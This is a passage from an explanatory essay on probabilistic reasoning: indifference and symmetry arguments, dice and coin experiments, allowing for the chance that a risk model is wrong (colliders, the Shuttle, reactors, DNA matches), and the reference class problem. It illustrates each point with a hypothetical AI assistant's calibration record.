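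*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) proposes replacing the two labels with a calculation. The forecaster chooses a loss function, calculates the expected loss of the best forecast available now, and then calculates how much particular new data should reduce it. With squared error, ten tosses of the magician's coin should reduce the expected loss on the next toss from 0.25 to 0.18, and no number of tosses could reduce it below 0.167. Ten tosses of the tested coin should reduce the expected loss by less than a ten-millionth. So it is worth tossing the magician's coin a few times before betting on it, but not the tested one.

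The easiest experiment for an AI assistant is often to ask the user a question. If a user asks for the chance of rolling a six without saying whether the die has six sides or twenty, the assistant can ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues point out that one research group classified the uncertainty from ambiguous questions as aleatoric, and so irreducible, while proposing to reduce it by asking users what they meant.

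### When a symmetry earns its probability

Both coins began at 1/2, but only the tested coin's 1/2 came from data. The other came from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favor any of them. This principle gives different answers depending on how one lists the possibilities. Listing a die's six faces gives a probability of 1/6 for a six, but listing only "six" and "not six" gives 1/2.

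It isn't always obvious which list is the natural one. Suppose a car took between one and two minutes to drive a mile. If all times in that range are equally likely, the probability that it took less than 90 seconds is 1/2. Its average speed was between 30 and 60 miles per hour, and if all those speeds are equally likely, the probability that it averaged more than 40 is 2/3. These are the same event, because a car that drives a mile in 90 seconds averages 40 miles per hour. The 0.92 for the magician's coin has the same weakness, since it depends on treating equal ranges of θ as equally likely. Another common starting point, a = b = 1/2, gives 0.95.

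Physics can provide a much better reason for 1/2. Imagine someone who tries to give a coin exactly 20 full turns in the air. The coin doesn't wobble, and it lands with its starting side up if it finishes within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns. The number of turns varies from toss to toss, following a normal distribution centered on 20.

| Standard deviation of the number of turns | Probability that the starting side lands up |
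|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.988 |
| 0.25 | 0.685 |
| 0.5 | 0.505 |
| 1 | 0.500 |

Someone who can control the toss to a tenth of a turn can nearly always get the side they want. Once the spread reaches a whole turn, the probability is 1/2 to eight decimal places, and aiming for 20.5 turns would not change that. The result alternates between the two sides every half turn, so a spread-out distribution covers about as much of one side's ranges as the other's. Mathematicians call this argument the method of arbitrary functions because the exact shape of the distribution hardly matters. It works whenever small changes in the starting conditions change the outcome and the probability of those conditions varies little from one range to the next. Each outcome's probability is then the share of starting conditions that lead to it.

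Those shares need not be equal. *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2023) describes a model by Diaconis, Holmes and Montgomery in which a hand-tossed coin wobbles as it spins, so it spends slightly more of its flight with the starting side up. From high-speed recordings of real tosses, the three estimated that a coin should land on its starting side about 51% of the time, whereas indifference between the two sides would give 50%.

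For a symmetry to justify a probability, therefore, the object must be symmetrical in the ways that affect how it lands, and whatever sets it moving must vary the starting conditions widely enough. An assistant told only that "a die has six faces" doesn't know whether either condition holds. A perfect die slid gently across a table fails the second condition, and so would a perfect coin in a precise enough tossing machine. The card assistant's 0.341 needs the same support, because one lazy shuffle doesn't mix a deck well.

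### Tests with dice and coins

Even good mechanisms turn out to be slightly wrong when people test them hard enough. *On the criterion that a given system of deviations from the probable* (Pearson, 1900) analyzes an experiment in which the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon threw twelve dice 26,306 times and counted the fives and sixes. He got 106,602, a proportion of 0.3377, whereas fair dice would average 105,224, or 1/3.

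The excess looks tiny, but it is 5.2 standard deviations. Pearson used the data to demonstrate a new method, now called the chi-squared test. He sorted the throws by how many of the twelve dice showed a five or six, squared the difference between the observed and expected number of throws in each group, divided by the expected number and added up the results. The total was 43.9, and he calculated the odds against so poor a fit from fair dice as 62,499 to 1. When he replaced 1/3 with 0.3377, the total fell to 17.8, and dice with that chance would fit at least as badly about 12% of the time. (A modern test would put this nearer 9%, to allow for Pearson having taken the 0.3377 from the same throws.)

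A likely cause is the hollowed-out pips. On a standard die, the five and six are opposite the two and one, so the faces with the most pips are slightly lighter and tend to land face up. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics*, an early textbook, says that deeply cut marks can upset a die's balance and that cheap dice are "generally very much out of truth".

Weldon's result supports assuming symmetry for most purposes, since the probability it gives was off by just over 1%. A bias of this size would typically take about 47,000 rolls of a single die to show up as an excess of two standard deviations. The mechanistic prediction was much less accurate in Pearson's other gambling example, the runs of red and black reported from roulette at Monte Carlo over two weeks in July 1892. He put the probability of a fair wheel producing so poor a fit at about 14.5 in 10^30. A mismatch that large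 is also a reason to check whether the data are genuine.

Bartoš and colleagues tested the prediction about wobbling coins. They had 48 people toss coins of 44 kinds a total of 350,757 times, recording which side was up before each toss. The coins landed on their starting side 178,079 times, or 50.8%, with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%. They landed heads 50.01% of the time. So the traditional 1/2 is right unless the person predicting the toss can see the starting side, which is slightly more likely to land up. The researchers calculated that someone who sees the starting side and makes a thousand one-dollar bets would win about 19 dollars on average.

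Earlier experimenters missed the bias because they didn't record the starting side. Pearson tossed a coin 24,000 times and got 12,012 tails, and the mathematician John Kerrich got 5,067 heads in 10,000 tosses. Those results support 1/2 for heads but can't be used to test the wobble. Outcome data can reveal a flaw in a mechanism only if they include the relevant variable.

The average also combines individual rates that ranged from 48.7% to 60.1%. The bias shrank with practice, perhaps because people learned to toss with less wobble, although Bartoš and colleagues can't rule out tiredness or waning attention. The participants also knew what the study was testing, and while the researchers think it unlikely that anyone steered the results, future tests should hide the aim from participants.

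Allowing for those differences greatly weakens the evidence. The data favor the predicted bias over no bias by a factor of 1.76 × 10^17 if the analysis assumes that every toss has the same chance of landing on its starting side, but by a factor of 2,359 if it allows that chance to differ between people. That is still very strong evidence, but tosses by one person share that person's unknown habits, so 350,757 tosses by 48 people contain much less information about people in general than the same number of tosses by different people would.

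### 120 sixes in 600 rolls

Suppose a die shows 120 sixes in 600 rolls, when a fair die would average 100. The probability of a six on the next roll is 0.200 if estimated from the observed frequency and 0.167 if estimated from the die's symmetry. A fair die would produce 120 or more sixes about 2% of the time, so the rolls are reason to suspect a bias but far from proof of one.

The answer depends on the weight behind the symmetry. If it is worth 10,000 rolls, then a = 1,666.7 and b = 8,333.3, and the probability is

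(1,666.7 + 120)/(10,000 + 600) = 0.169.

If it is worth only 60 rolls, then a = 10 and b = 50, and the probability is

(10 + 120)/(60 + 600) = 0.197.

Someone who chooses 10,000 or 60 should be able to defend the choice. One possible defense is earlier rolls of the same die. If it has already given about 1,667 sixes in 10,000 rolls, and nobody has damaged or swapped it since, the weight is 10,000. Usually there are no such rolls, and the defense has to come from other dice. What matters then is how much the chance of a six varies among dice from the same source. If the average chance is p and the standard deviation between dice is s, the matching weight is

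a + b = p(1 − p)/s² − 1.

A weight of 10,000 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.0037, so nearly all dice from the source would have a chance of a six between 0.159 and 0.174. That could be reasonable for precision dice from a maker who tests them. A weight of 60 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.048, so most dice would have a chance of a six between about 0.07 and 0.26. That would suit a box of homemade or possibly loaded dice.

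As a rough check, if a die's chance of a five or six typically differs from 1/3 by 0.0044, as Weldon's average of 0.3377 does, the formula gives a weight of about 11,700 rolls. This is probably too high, because Weldon's figure is an average over twelve dice, and individual dice may have differed more. In the coin study, rates varied enough between people (a standard deviation of 0.0156) that a forecast for a new person's tosses should start with a weight of only about 1,000, even though the average comes from 350,757 tosses. Without the four people with the highest rates, the weight would be about 4,800.

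How the die was chosen also matters. If someone rolled 100 fair dice 600 times each, about two of them would show 120 or more sixes. If a user showed the assistant only the most extreme of these, it could look loaded even though it was fair.

The beta formula puts the estimate halfway between the probability from symmetry and the observed frequency when the number of rolls equals the weight. This works well when the rolls are roughly what one would expect from such dice, but badly otherwise. Suppose the die continues the same way and shows 1,200 sixes in 6,000 rolls. With a weight of 10,000, the estimate is 0.179, which makes little sense. A precision die would almost never be biased enough to have a probability of 0.179, and if this isn't a precision die, there is no reason to pull the estimate so far below the observed 0.200.

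The remedy is to assign some probability at the start to the die not being what it seems. Say the assistant gives 99% to a precision die, with a weight of 10,000, and 1% to a dubious die, with a weight of 60. A dubious die is about twice as likely as a precision die to produce 120 sixes in 600 rolls, so the 1% rises to 2% and the estimate stays at 0.169. A dubious die is over 100,000 times as likely to produce 1,200 sixes in 6,000 rolls. After that result, the assistant should be more than 99.9% sure that the die is dubious, and its estimate should be 0.200. It can update this far because it assigned some probability to the symmetry assumption being wrong. Otherwise, even a very long run of sixes would have moved its estimate too slowly.

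### Rolls of a die and answers about dice

None of these updates used the assistant's calibration record. Suppose it has answered 2,000 earlier questions about dice, and 97% of its answers matched a textbook that assumes fair dice. Those answers aren't evidence that this die is fair, because the score would be the same if this die were loaded. If the assistant counted the answers as 2,000 more rolls, a sixth of them sixes, its estimate would fall from 0.197 to 0.174 even though nobody had rolled the die again.

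The pump's record is harder to classify because each entry records what happened to a pump and also tests one of the assistant's forecasts. The designer can use the same failures to revise the model's failure rates or to adjust its forecasts afterward, but not both.

Like the card assistant's 96%, the 97% matters only because the calculation behind the 0.197 might be wrong.

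## Allow for the chance that the model or calculation is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound, and reasoning can look convincing and still be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what this means for reports on possible catastrophes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the report's argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), but the people who have to act on it need P(X). By the laws of probability,

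P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening even if the argument were flawed. P(X) is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported one in a billion. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much better explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. Similarly, a report that calls a catastrophe impossible establishes only that P(X | A) is zero.

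### When the correction matters

The card assistant gets 4% of its problems wrong, so take P(not A) to be 0.04. Suppose its developers look up the mistaken answers to problems like the five-card one and find that the true values averaged 0.30. The probability of an ace becomes

0.96 × 0.3412 + 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.340,

which is hardly a change from 0.341. Even if nobody knew anything about the error cases, P(X | not A) would have to lie between 0 and 1, and the answer between 0.328 and 0.368.

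Now suppose the assistant calculates a one-in-a-million risk, with the same 4% error rate, and the risk is 1% when the model is wrong. The probability becomes

0.96 × 0.000001 + 0.04 × 0.01 = 0.0004,

or about 4 in 10,000, which is 400 times the calculated figure. This table keeps the 4% and the 1% fixed and varies the calculated risk.

| Calculated risk | Risk after allowing for error |
|---|---|
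| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10.4 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 735 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 2,500 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 2,500 |

On these figures, improving a design so that the calculated risk falls from one in a million to one in a billion barely reduces the overall risk, while halving the error rate of the calculations would nearly halve it. The calibration record therefore matters most when the mechanistic probability is extreme.

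Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it. The ace's probability, for example, fell slightly. But if the calculated probability is one in a billion, almost any other value is higher, so doubt should raise it. Likewise, doubt should lower a calculated probability close to 1.

The correction is not always worth making. Ord and colleagues note that an additional one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths deserves attention, but an additional one-in-a-million chance of a house fire does not.

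### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To find the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer might take Newton's mechanics as the theory. The model specifies which bodies to include and their positions, speeds and masses. The calculations then get a probability out of the model. The theory and model don't have to be exactly true. They need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. If T, M and C stand for an adequate theory, an adequate model and correct calculations, then

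P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C),

assuming that slips in the calculations are no more likely when the theory or model is bad.

Theories, models and calculations have each failed in well-known cases. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out radioactivity, a source of heat that nobody knew about yet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

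It is harder to say how often such failures happen. Ord and colleagues collect several rough indications:

- Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers. One statistical model suggests that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1% to 2% of drug administrations.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

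They conclude that 1 mistake in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess for risk analysts. None of these figures measures risk analysis directly. Most flaws never lead to a retraction, and many rounding errors don't affect a paper's conclusions.

Developers of an AI system are better placed because they can check its logged answers, but they need to know which errors those checks can catch. An answer key for card problems assumes a thorough shuffle, so checking against it can reveal counting mistakes but not a bad shuffle. The assistant's 4% is therefore mostly an estimate of calculation errors, and the full P(not A) is higher.

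The error rate may also be much higher among extreme answers. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the problems an assistant receives has a true answer below one in a million. Suppose the assistant makes mistakes on 4% of all problems, and 5% of those mistakes produce a number that small. Out of a million problems, it will correctly give such an answer 960 times and wrongly 2,000 times. About two thirds of its answers below one in a million will be wrong, even though 96% of all its answers are right.

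### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to two particle colliders, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. Some people worried that a collider might produce "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself, or a black hole that would swallow it.

The usual reply is that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years, and the Moon and stars are still there. An influential paper used this evidence to put the risk from strange matter at less than 2 in a billion per year of running RHIC. Its argument has about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

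The argument had a flaw. In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. After correcting for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion per year.

Ord and colleagues rightly present this as proof that experts can overlook a serious flaw in an important safety argument. It also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, since the corrected bound was lower than the original. Most ways a 30-step argument can go wrong don't tend to make strange matter dangerous, so P(X | not A) could be very small.

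Ord and colleagues ask how low P(X | not A) would have to be for the Large Hadron Collider experiment to be acceptable, rather than trying to estimate it. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster could be at most 1,000/6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being unsound, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15%. They consider it overbold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument, and conclude that the safety report should not have been the final word.

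Lowering P(X | A) does not solve this problem. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds of a black-hole disaster, but Michelangelo Mangano, a co-author of the main safety analysis, spoke in a talk of probabilities below 1 in 10^40. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the argument is unsound, P(X) is practically the same whether P(X | A) is 1 in 10^40 or 1 in a trillion.

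A better answer is to add arguments that don't depend on each other, as Mangano and Steven Giddings did. They argued that several physical theories imply that small black holes would evaporate at once. If they don't, black holes from cosmic rays should keep their electric charge and get stuck in the Earth, so the planet's survival would be evidence of safety. If that is wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the risk left by the one before.

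### Shuttle flights

No one can check the collider estimates against a record of disasters, but the Space Shuttle has such a record. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the 1986 loss of the Shuttle Challenger. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's management. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

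The record of earlier rockets pointed to a much higher risk. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 24, and the Shuttle used two such rockets on each flight. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs and that special care might get the figure below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those figures came from unmanned rockets and that for a manned craft "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

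Feynman made a similar estimate for the main engines. They had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one new surprise. Since an engine runs for about 500 seconds on each mission, that is 1 failure in 500 per engine per mission, not counting known but unsolved problems. The manufacturer's engineers estimated the risk at 1 in 10,000, NASA's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

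NASA flew 135 Shuttle missions and lost two orbiters, Challenger and Columbia. The probability of two or more losses would be 39% if the risk were 1 in 100 per flight, but below one in a million if the risk were 1 in 100,000.

Even before the first launch, the model-error formula would have given a much higher risk than management's 1 in 100,000. Someone who was 90% sure of management's analysis, and who accepted the engineers' 1 in 100 if it was wrong, should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. The formula also allows the estimate to change after an accident. Challenger broke up on the program's 25th flight. An observer who had begun 99% sure of 1 in 100,000, with the other 1% on 1 in 100, should then have been only 11% sure of management's figure. Someone who had treated 1 in 100,000 as certain would have had to keep that figure and attribute the accident to very bad luck.

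Feynman also described a model that seemed more precise than it was. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's rockets on earlier flights, and NASA predicted the depth of the erosion with a formula fitted to data on a similar material. Some of the data points were twice or half the value given by the formula. Because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal failed in a test, officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that the erosion was a sign that nobody understood the mechanism well enough to calculate a safety margin.

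### Nuclear reactors

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the events that could start one, working out which safety systems would then have to fail, and combining the probabilities. The first large study of this kind, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, put the risk of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects* (Rose and Sweeting, 2018) compares this estimate with the actual record. By the end of 2011, the world's power reactors had run for 14,766 reactor-years and had four core-melt accidents, counting the three reactors at Fukushima as one accident. That is a rate of 1 in 3,700 per reactor-year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 in 13,548 to 1 in 1,442.

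At 1 in 20,000, the expected number of accidents was 0.74, and the probability of four or more was about 0.7%. The study's figure therefore looks too low for the world's reactors. It may have been less wrong for the typical American reactors the study examined, because two of the four accidents happened at reactors with very different designs, Chernobyl and one in Scotland. Later studies of particular reactors gave average risks from 4 to 340 in a million per year, a range that includes the observed 270 in a million.

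Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, found a wider gap for accidents that release a lot of radioactivity. Even the least optimistic of the usual estimates implied about 0.1 such releases in the history of nuclear power, but they counted two to four. Because they considered such small numbers unreliable, they also looked at 99 nuclear accidents and incidents of all sizes, and found that those costing over a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the models implied. This comparison mixes different kinds of facility, but it doesn't rest on a handful of disasters.

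They also explain that a typical analysis covers one reactor in an ideal environment, with well-run operations and only unintentional human errors. It largely leaves out regional disasters and failures that cause further failures. At Fukushima, an earthquake and tsunami led to the destruction of three reactors. Rechecking the arithmetic would not have raised the estimate, because the fault was in the model.

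One can also treat a study like this as evidence to weigh against experience. In *Expert Opinion and Statistical Evidence*, Apostolakis and Mosleh (1979) started with a distribution for the core-melt frequency based on operating experience, including near misses, and used Bayes's theorem to update it with the 1975 study's estimate, treating that estimate as an expert's opinion. This approach fits better than the formula when a study is probably off by some factor, because the formula treats an argument as either sound or unsound.

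### DNA matches

When a forensic laboratory reports that a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, the random-match probability is the chance that an unrelated person would match too. It comes from a genetic model and can be below one in a billion. But a laboratory can also report a match because someone switched two tubes or contaminated a sample. If the random-match probability is r and the chance of a false match through error is e, the probability of a reported match with someone who did not leave the sample is

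r + e(1 − r).

If r is one in a billion and e is, for illustration, 1 in 1,000, their sum is for practical purposes 1 in 1,000, and making r smaller would not change it. If, before the test, the suspect was just as likely to have left the sample as each of 10,000 other people, a match from a laboratory that never made mistakes would make it 99.999% likely that the sample was the suspect's. With the error rate included, the probability is 9%.

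A match from a second laboratory, using separately collected samples and making errors independently, would raise the probability from 9% to 99%, but retesting the same mislabeled tube would not change it.

Police in Germany, Austria and France spent years looking for a woman whose DNA had turned up in samples from about 40 crime scenes. In 2009 they discovered that the DNA belonged to a worker at the factory that supplied their cotton swabs. The mistake was the assumption that DNA on a swab must have come from the crime scene. The laboratories were right that the samples all came from one woman, and the random-match calculation was not at fault.

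### Confidence inside and outside an argument

The blogger Scott Alexander brought the same idea to a wider audience in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (2010). He imagines an election model that puts the incumbent's chance of winning above 999,999,999 in a billion, which is the confidence inside the argument, P(X | A). The confidence outside it, P(X), has to be lower because election models fail much more often than one time in a billion.

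Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who calculated that a living cell had a 1 in 10^4,478,296 chance of assembling at random, and took this as the probability that there is no creator. Alexander calls this "possibly the most wrong anyone has ever been." Even perfect arithmetic wouldn't support that conclusion, because biologists don't think that cells arose by a single random assembly of their parts.

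Komponisto's *Advancing Certainty* had already made the opposing case on the same forum. It criticizes a test in which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky asked himself whether he could make a million statements as well supported as "The Large Hadron Collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He thought he could not. Komponisto argues that this test makes people doubt precise calculations out of general unease, though doubt about a model is a belief like any other and needs a reason. On this view, if Kelvin's calculation failed, we should find out why, fix the fault and then stop citing Kelvin against calculations that no longer have it.

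This is a poor argument against a calibration record, though it is a good one against a vague appeal to science having been wrong before. A developer who knows that an assistant gets 4% of its calculations wrong has a specific reason to doubt the next one, even without knowing what the mistake would be. Fixing known faults should lower the error rate, but the developer can measure by how much only from new results.

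However, one commenter on komponisto's essay went too far in arguing that if you make one mistake in every 100,000 calculations, you should never assign a probability below 1 in 100,000. Such a minimum leads to absurd results. In a lottery with a million tickets and one winner, an assistant that never gives a probability below 1% would give every ticket a 1% chance, as though it expected 10,000 winners. If the prize were $100, the assistant would value each ticket at $1 and pay a million dollars for the full set, which is certain to win only $100. With a minimum of 1 in 100,000, it would lose less money but still act as though it expected ten winners.

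The model-error formula doesn't have this problem, because P(X | not A) can be tiny too. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 4% chance that the draw is rigged. If it is, one of the million tickets will still win, and the assistant has no reason to think it will be the user's. So P(X | not A) is also one in a million, and so is P(X). If the 4% is instead the chance that there are only 100,000 tickets, P(X) rises to just 1.36 in a million.

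Another commenter made a similar point about the lottery. A wrong calculation isn't evidence that the ticket will win, so if the calculation fails, one should go back to roughly the probability one would have given without it. That probability is very low for a lottery ticket and, based on the history of rockets, about 1 in 50 for a rocket of a mature design. People disagree about what it should be for a collider, so the formula alone can't settle that argument.

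Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid everything, even though nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They say there is no plausible way for it to do so, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the two risks cancel out. They also allow for the chance that their own argument is wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that one should take a reported one-in-a-billion risk at face value. If their method gives one in a million, the weighted average is still about one in 10 million, 100 times the reported figure.

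### Estimating the risk when the model is wrong

A developer with enough logged mistakes can estimate P(X | not A) directly from them, as with the 0.30 for the card problems. The estimate comes from how often X happened, or what the correct probabilities were, in cases where the system had given a similar answer and was wrong. If there are too few mistakes to learn from, the developer can use the base rate of X in similar situations, provided that it doesn't depend on the argument in doubt.

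For rare disasters, it usually helps to list the possible failures separately. Suppose an assistant calculates a one-in-a-million chance that a storage tank will rupture this year. The engineers using the assistant might fill in a table like this one, whose figures are invented.

| What is wrong | Probability | Risk of rupture in that case | Contribution, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96% | 1 in a million | 1 |
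| Calculation: a slip in the code | 3% | 1 in 10,000 | 3 |
| Model: it leaves out corrosion | 0.9% | 1 in 100 | 90 |
| Theory: the steel does not behave as expected | 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 100 |

The total is 194 in a million, or about 1 in 5,000. Three quarters of the possible errors are coding mistakes, but they contribute almost none of the risk. Rechecking the code would therefore be much less useful than inspecting the tank for corrosion or testing a sample of the steel. The engineers' guesses in the lower rows may be poor, but the table shows which of them affect the total most.

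Sometimes nobody can defend even a rough figure for P(X | not A). For the ace this doesn't matter, since the answer can't be far from 0.341 anyway. For a one-in-a-million risk with a 4% chance of error, we know only that the probability is between about one in a million and 4%. It then makes sense to work backward from the decision, as Ord and colleagues did with the collider. Suppose the tank's owner will accept a risk of up to 1 in 1,000. Continuing to use the tank is sound if P(X | not A) is below 2.5%. The engineers may be able to tell whether it is, even if they can't estimate it more precisely.

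If they can't, the assistant should not present one in a million as the risk. It can report that the calculation gives one in a million, that about 4% of its calculations are wrong, and that it has no estimate of the risk in those cases. The owner then knows that the decision depends on more checking.

Independent checks help because they raise P(A). If two methods each fail 4% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both will fail only 0.16% of the time. If both calculations put the risk at one in a million, and the risk is 1% when both are wrong, adding the second calculation lowers the overall risk from about 400 in a million to about 17 in a million. If the second method repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the overall risk is still about 200 in a million. Running the same language model again is probably closer to that case, or worse. A program written from scratch can catch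 calculation errors, but if it uses the same model of the tank, it will also leave out corrosion.

Ord and colleagues suggest two other checks. If a model predicts small accidents as well as large ones, engineers can compare its predictions for small accidents with the record, as Sornette and colleagues did for reactors. An organization can also have one team estimate the risk while another tries to show that it is higher, with each criticizing the other's work over several rounds. These checks can reveal faults in the model and the theory that may never show up in an assistant's score on past calculations.

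The 4% error rate in the tank example came from card problems. An assistant that counts aces correctly 96% of the time might be much better or much worse at predicting whether steel will crack, so the engineers need to find out which before they use its record.

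## Choose which past cases count and how many are enough

The tank's engineers could use the assistant's error rate on all calculations, on engineering calculations, on calculations about steel, or on calculations about steel tanks since its last update. A narrower set of calculations contains cases more like this one, but fewer of them.

The reference class problem is that one case belongs to many classes with different rates. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a story that L. Jonathan Cohen invented and Renée Bolinger later extended. In the story, nearly everyone at a rodeo got in without paying. Alfred, a Canadian former Boy Scout, was in the crowd, and nobody knows whether he paid.

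| Group at the rodeo | Share who did not pay |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 99% |
| Canadians | 33% |
| Former Boy Scouts | 10% |

Alfred belongs to all three groups and is the only Canadian former scout there. If all three percentages are correct, what is the probability that he didn't pay?

### Reichenbach's rule

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which one has reliable statistics. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, gives the example of a neighbor's dachshund, Flint. If 5% of dogs have fleas, and that is all one knows, the probability that Flint has fleas is 0.05. Someone who also knows the rate among dachshunds should use that instead. Philosophers use the term "direct inference" for this step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member.

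For Alfred, the rule eliminates the 99%, because the Canadians and the former scouts are both narrower groups than the whole crowd. But neither group contains the other, so the rule doesn't determine whether to use 33% or 10%. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases until one has statistics on the overlap.

The word "reliable" matters because the narrowest class that contains Alfred is Alfred alone, and its rate is either 0% or 100%, which doesn't help someone who doesn't know which. The philosopher Henry Kyburg proposed writing each class's rate as an interval. If the broader class's interval fits inside the narrower one's, the narrower class doesn't override it. Suppose 25% of Californians have a degree, and all we know about southern Californians is that the figure is between 10% and 40%. We should use 25% for a southern Californian too. But we should not use 25% if we know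 the southern figure is between 30% and 40%.

Thorn argues that Kyburg's test sometimes leads us to keep the broader class when we shouldn't, but it is still a useful check against trusting narrow classes too readily. If an assistant got 19 of 20 questions right in some category, its true rate in that category could be anything from 75% to nearly 100%. That range includes an overall rate of 80%, so under Kyburg's test the 20 answers aren't enough to replace the overall rate.

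Kyburg also noticed that a narrow class can be worthless. An example is the class made up of Flint and every dachshund that died before the age of twelve. Almost none of its members reach twelve, but only because whoever defined the class picked dogs that had died younger. Developers make a milder version of this mistake when they drop an assistant's failures that seem untypical. They can avoid it by defining the classes before they see the outcomes, using only information that was available when the assistant answered.

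### Two classes that overlap

Some philosophers think Reichenbach gave up too early on cases like Alfred's. Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* compares three rules for combining the rates of two overlapping classes. Let r₁ and r₂ be those rates and u the rate in the whole population, which here is everyone at the rodeo.

| Rule | Probability for a member of both classes | For Alfred |
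|---|---|---|
| Kyburg and Teng | somewhere between r₁ and r₂ | 0.10 to 0.33 |
| Pollock | r₁r₂(1 − u) / [r₁r₂(1 − u) + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)u] | 0.0006 |
| Thorn | r₁r₂ / [r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)] | 0.05 |

John Pollock's formula is easier to follow in odds. For the crowd as a whole, the odds that someone didn't pay are 99 to 1. For a scout they are 1 to 9, which is 891 times lower, and for a Canadian they are 1 to 2, which is 198 times lower. Applying both reductions to Alfred gives odds of 1 to 1,782 that he didn't pay. Bayes's theorem gives the same answer if being a scout and being Canadian are independent among the people who paid, and also among those who didn't.

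Thorn's formula is Pollock's with u set to one half. Thorn objects that Pollock's answers become extreme when u is close to 0 or 1. For example, if 1% of a population has some property, and half the members of each of two classes have it, Pollock's formula gives 99% for someone in both classes. This seems less strange given that membership in either class alone raises the probability from 1% to 50%. The weak point is the independence assumption. Perhaps most of the scouts and most of the Canadians paid because they used the one gate where someone was checking tickets. In that case, learning that Alfred belongs to both groups adds little evidence beyond learning that he belongs to one.

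The same difficulty arises with an AI system's record. Suppose an assistant is right on 80% of all questions, 95% of probability puzzles and 60% of questions about photographs. For a probability puzzle in a photograph, Pollock's formula gives 88%. But if the assistant fails on photographs because it misreads 40% of them, it will get about 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%, of these puzzles right, which is below both the puzzle and photograph rates and outside Kyburg and Teng's interval. Knowing why the assistant fails helps more here than any of the formulas. A developer who doesn't know why should test it on some photographed puzzles, or report the range of answers and the assumption behind each.

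### A mechanism has a reference class too

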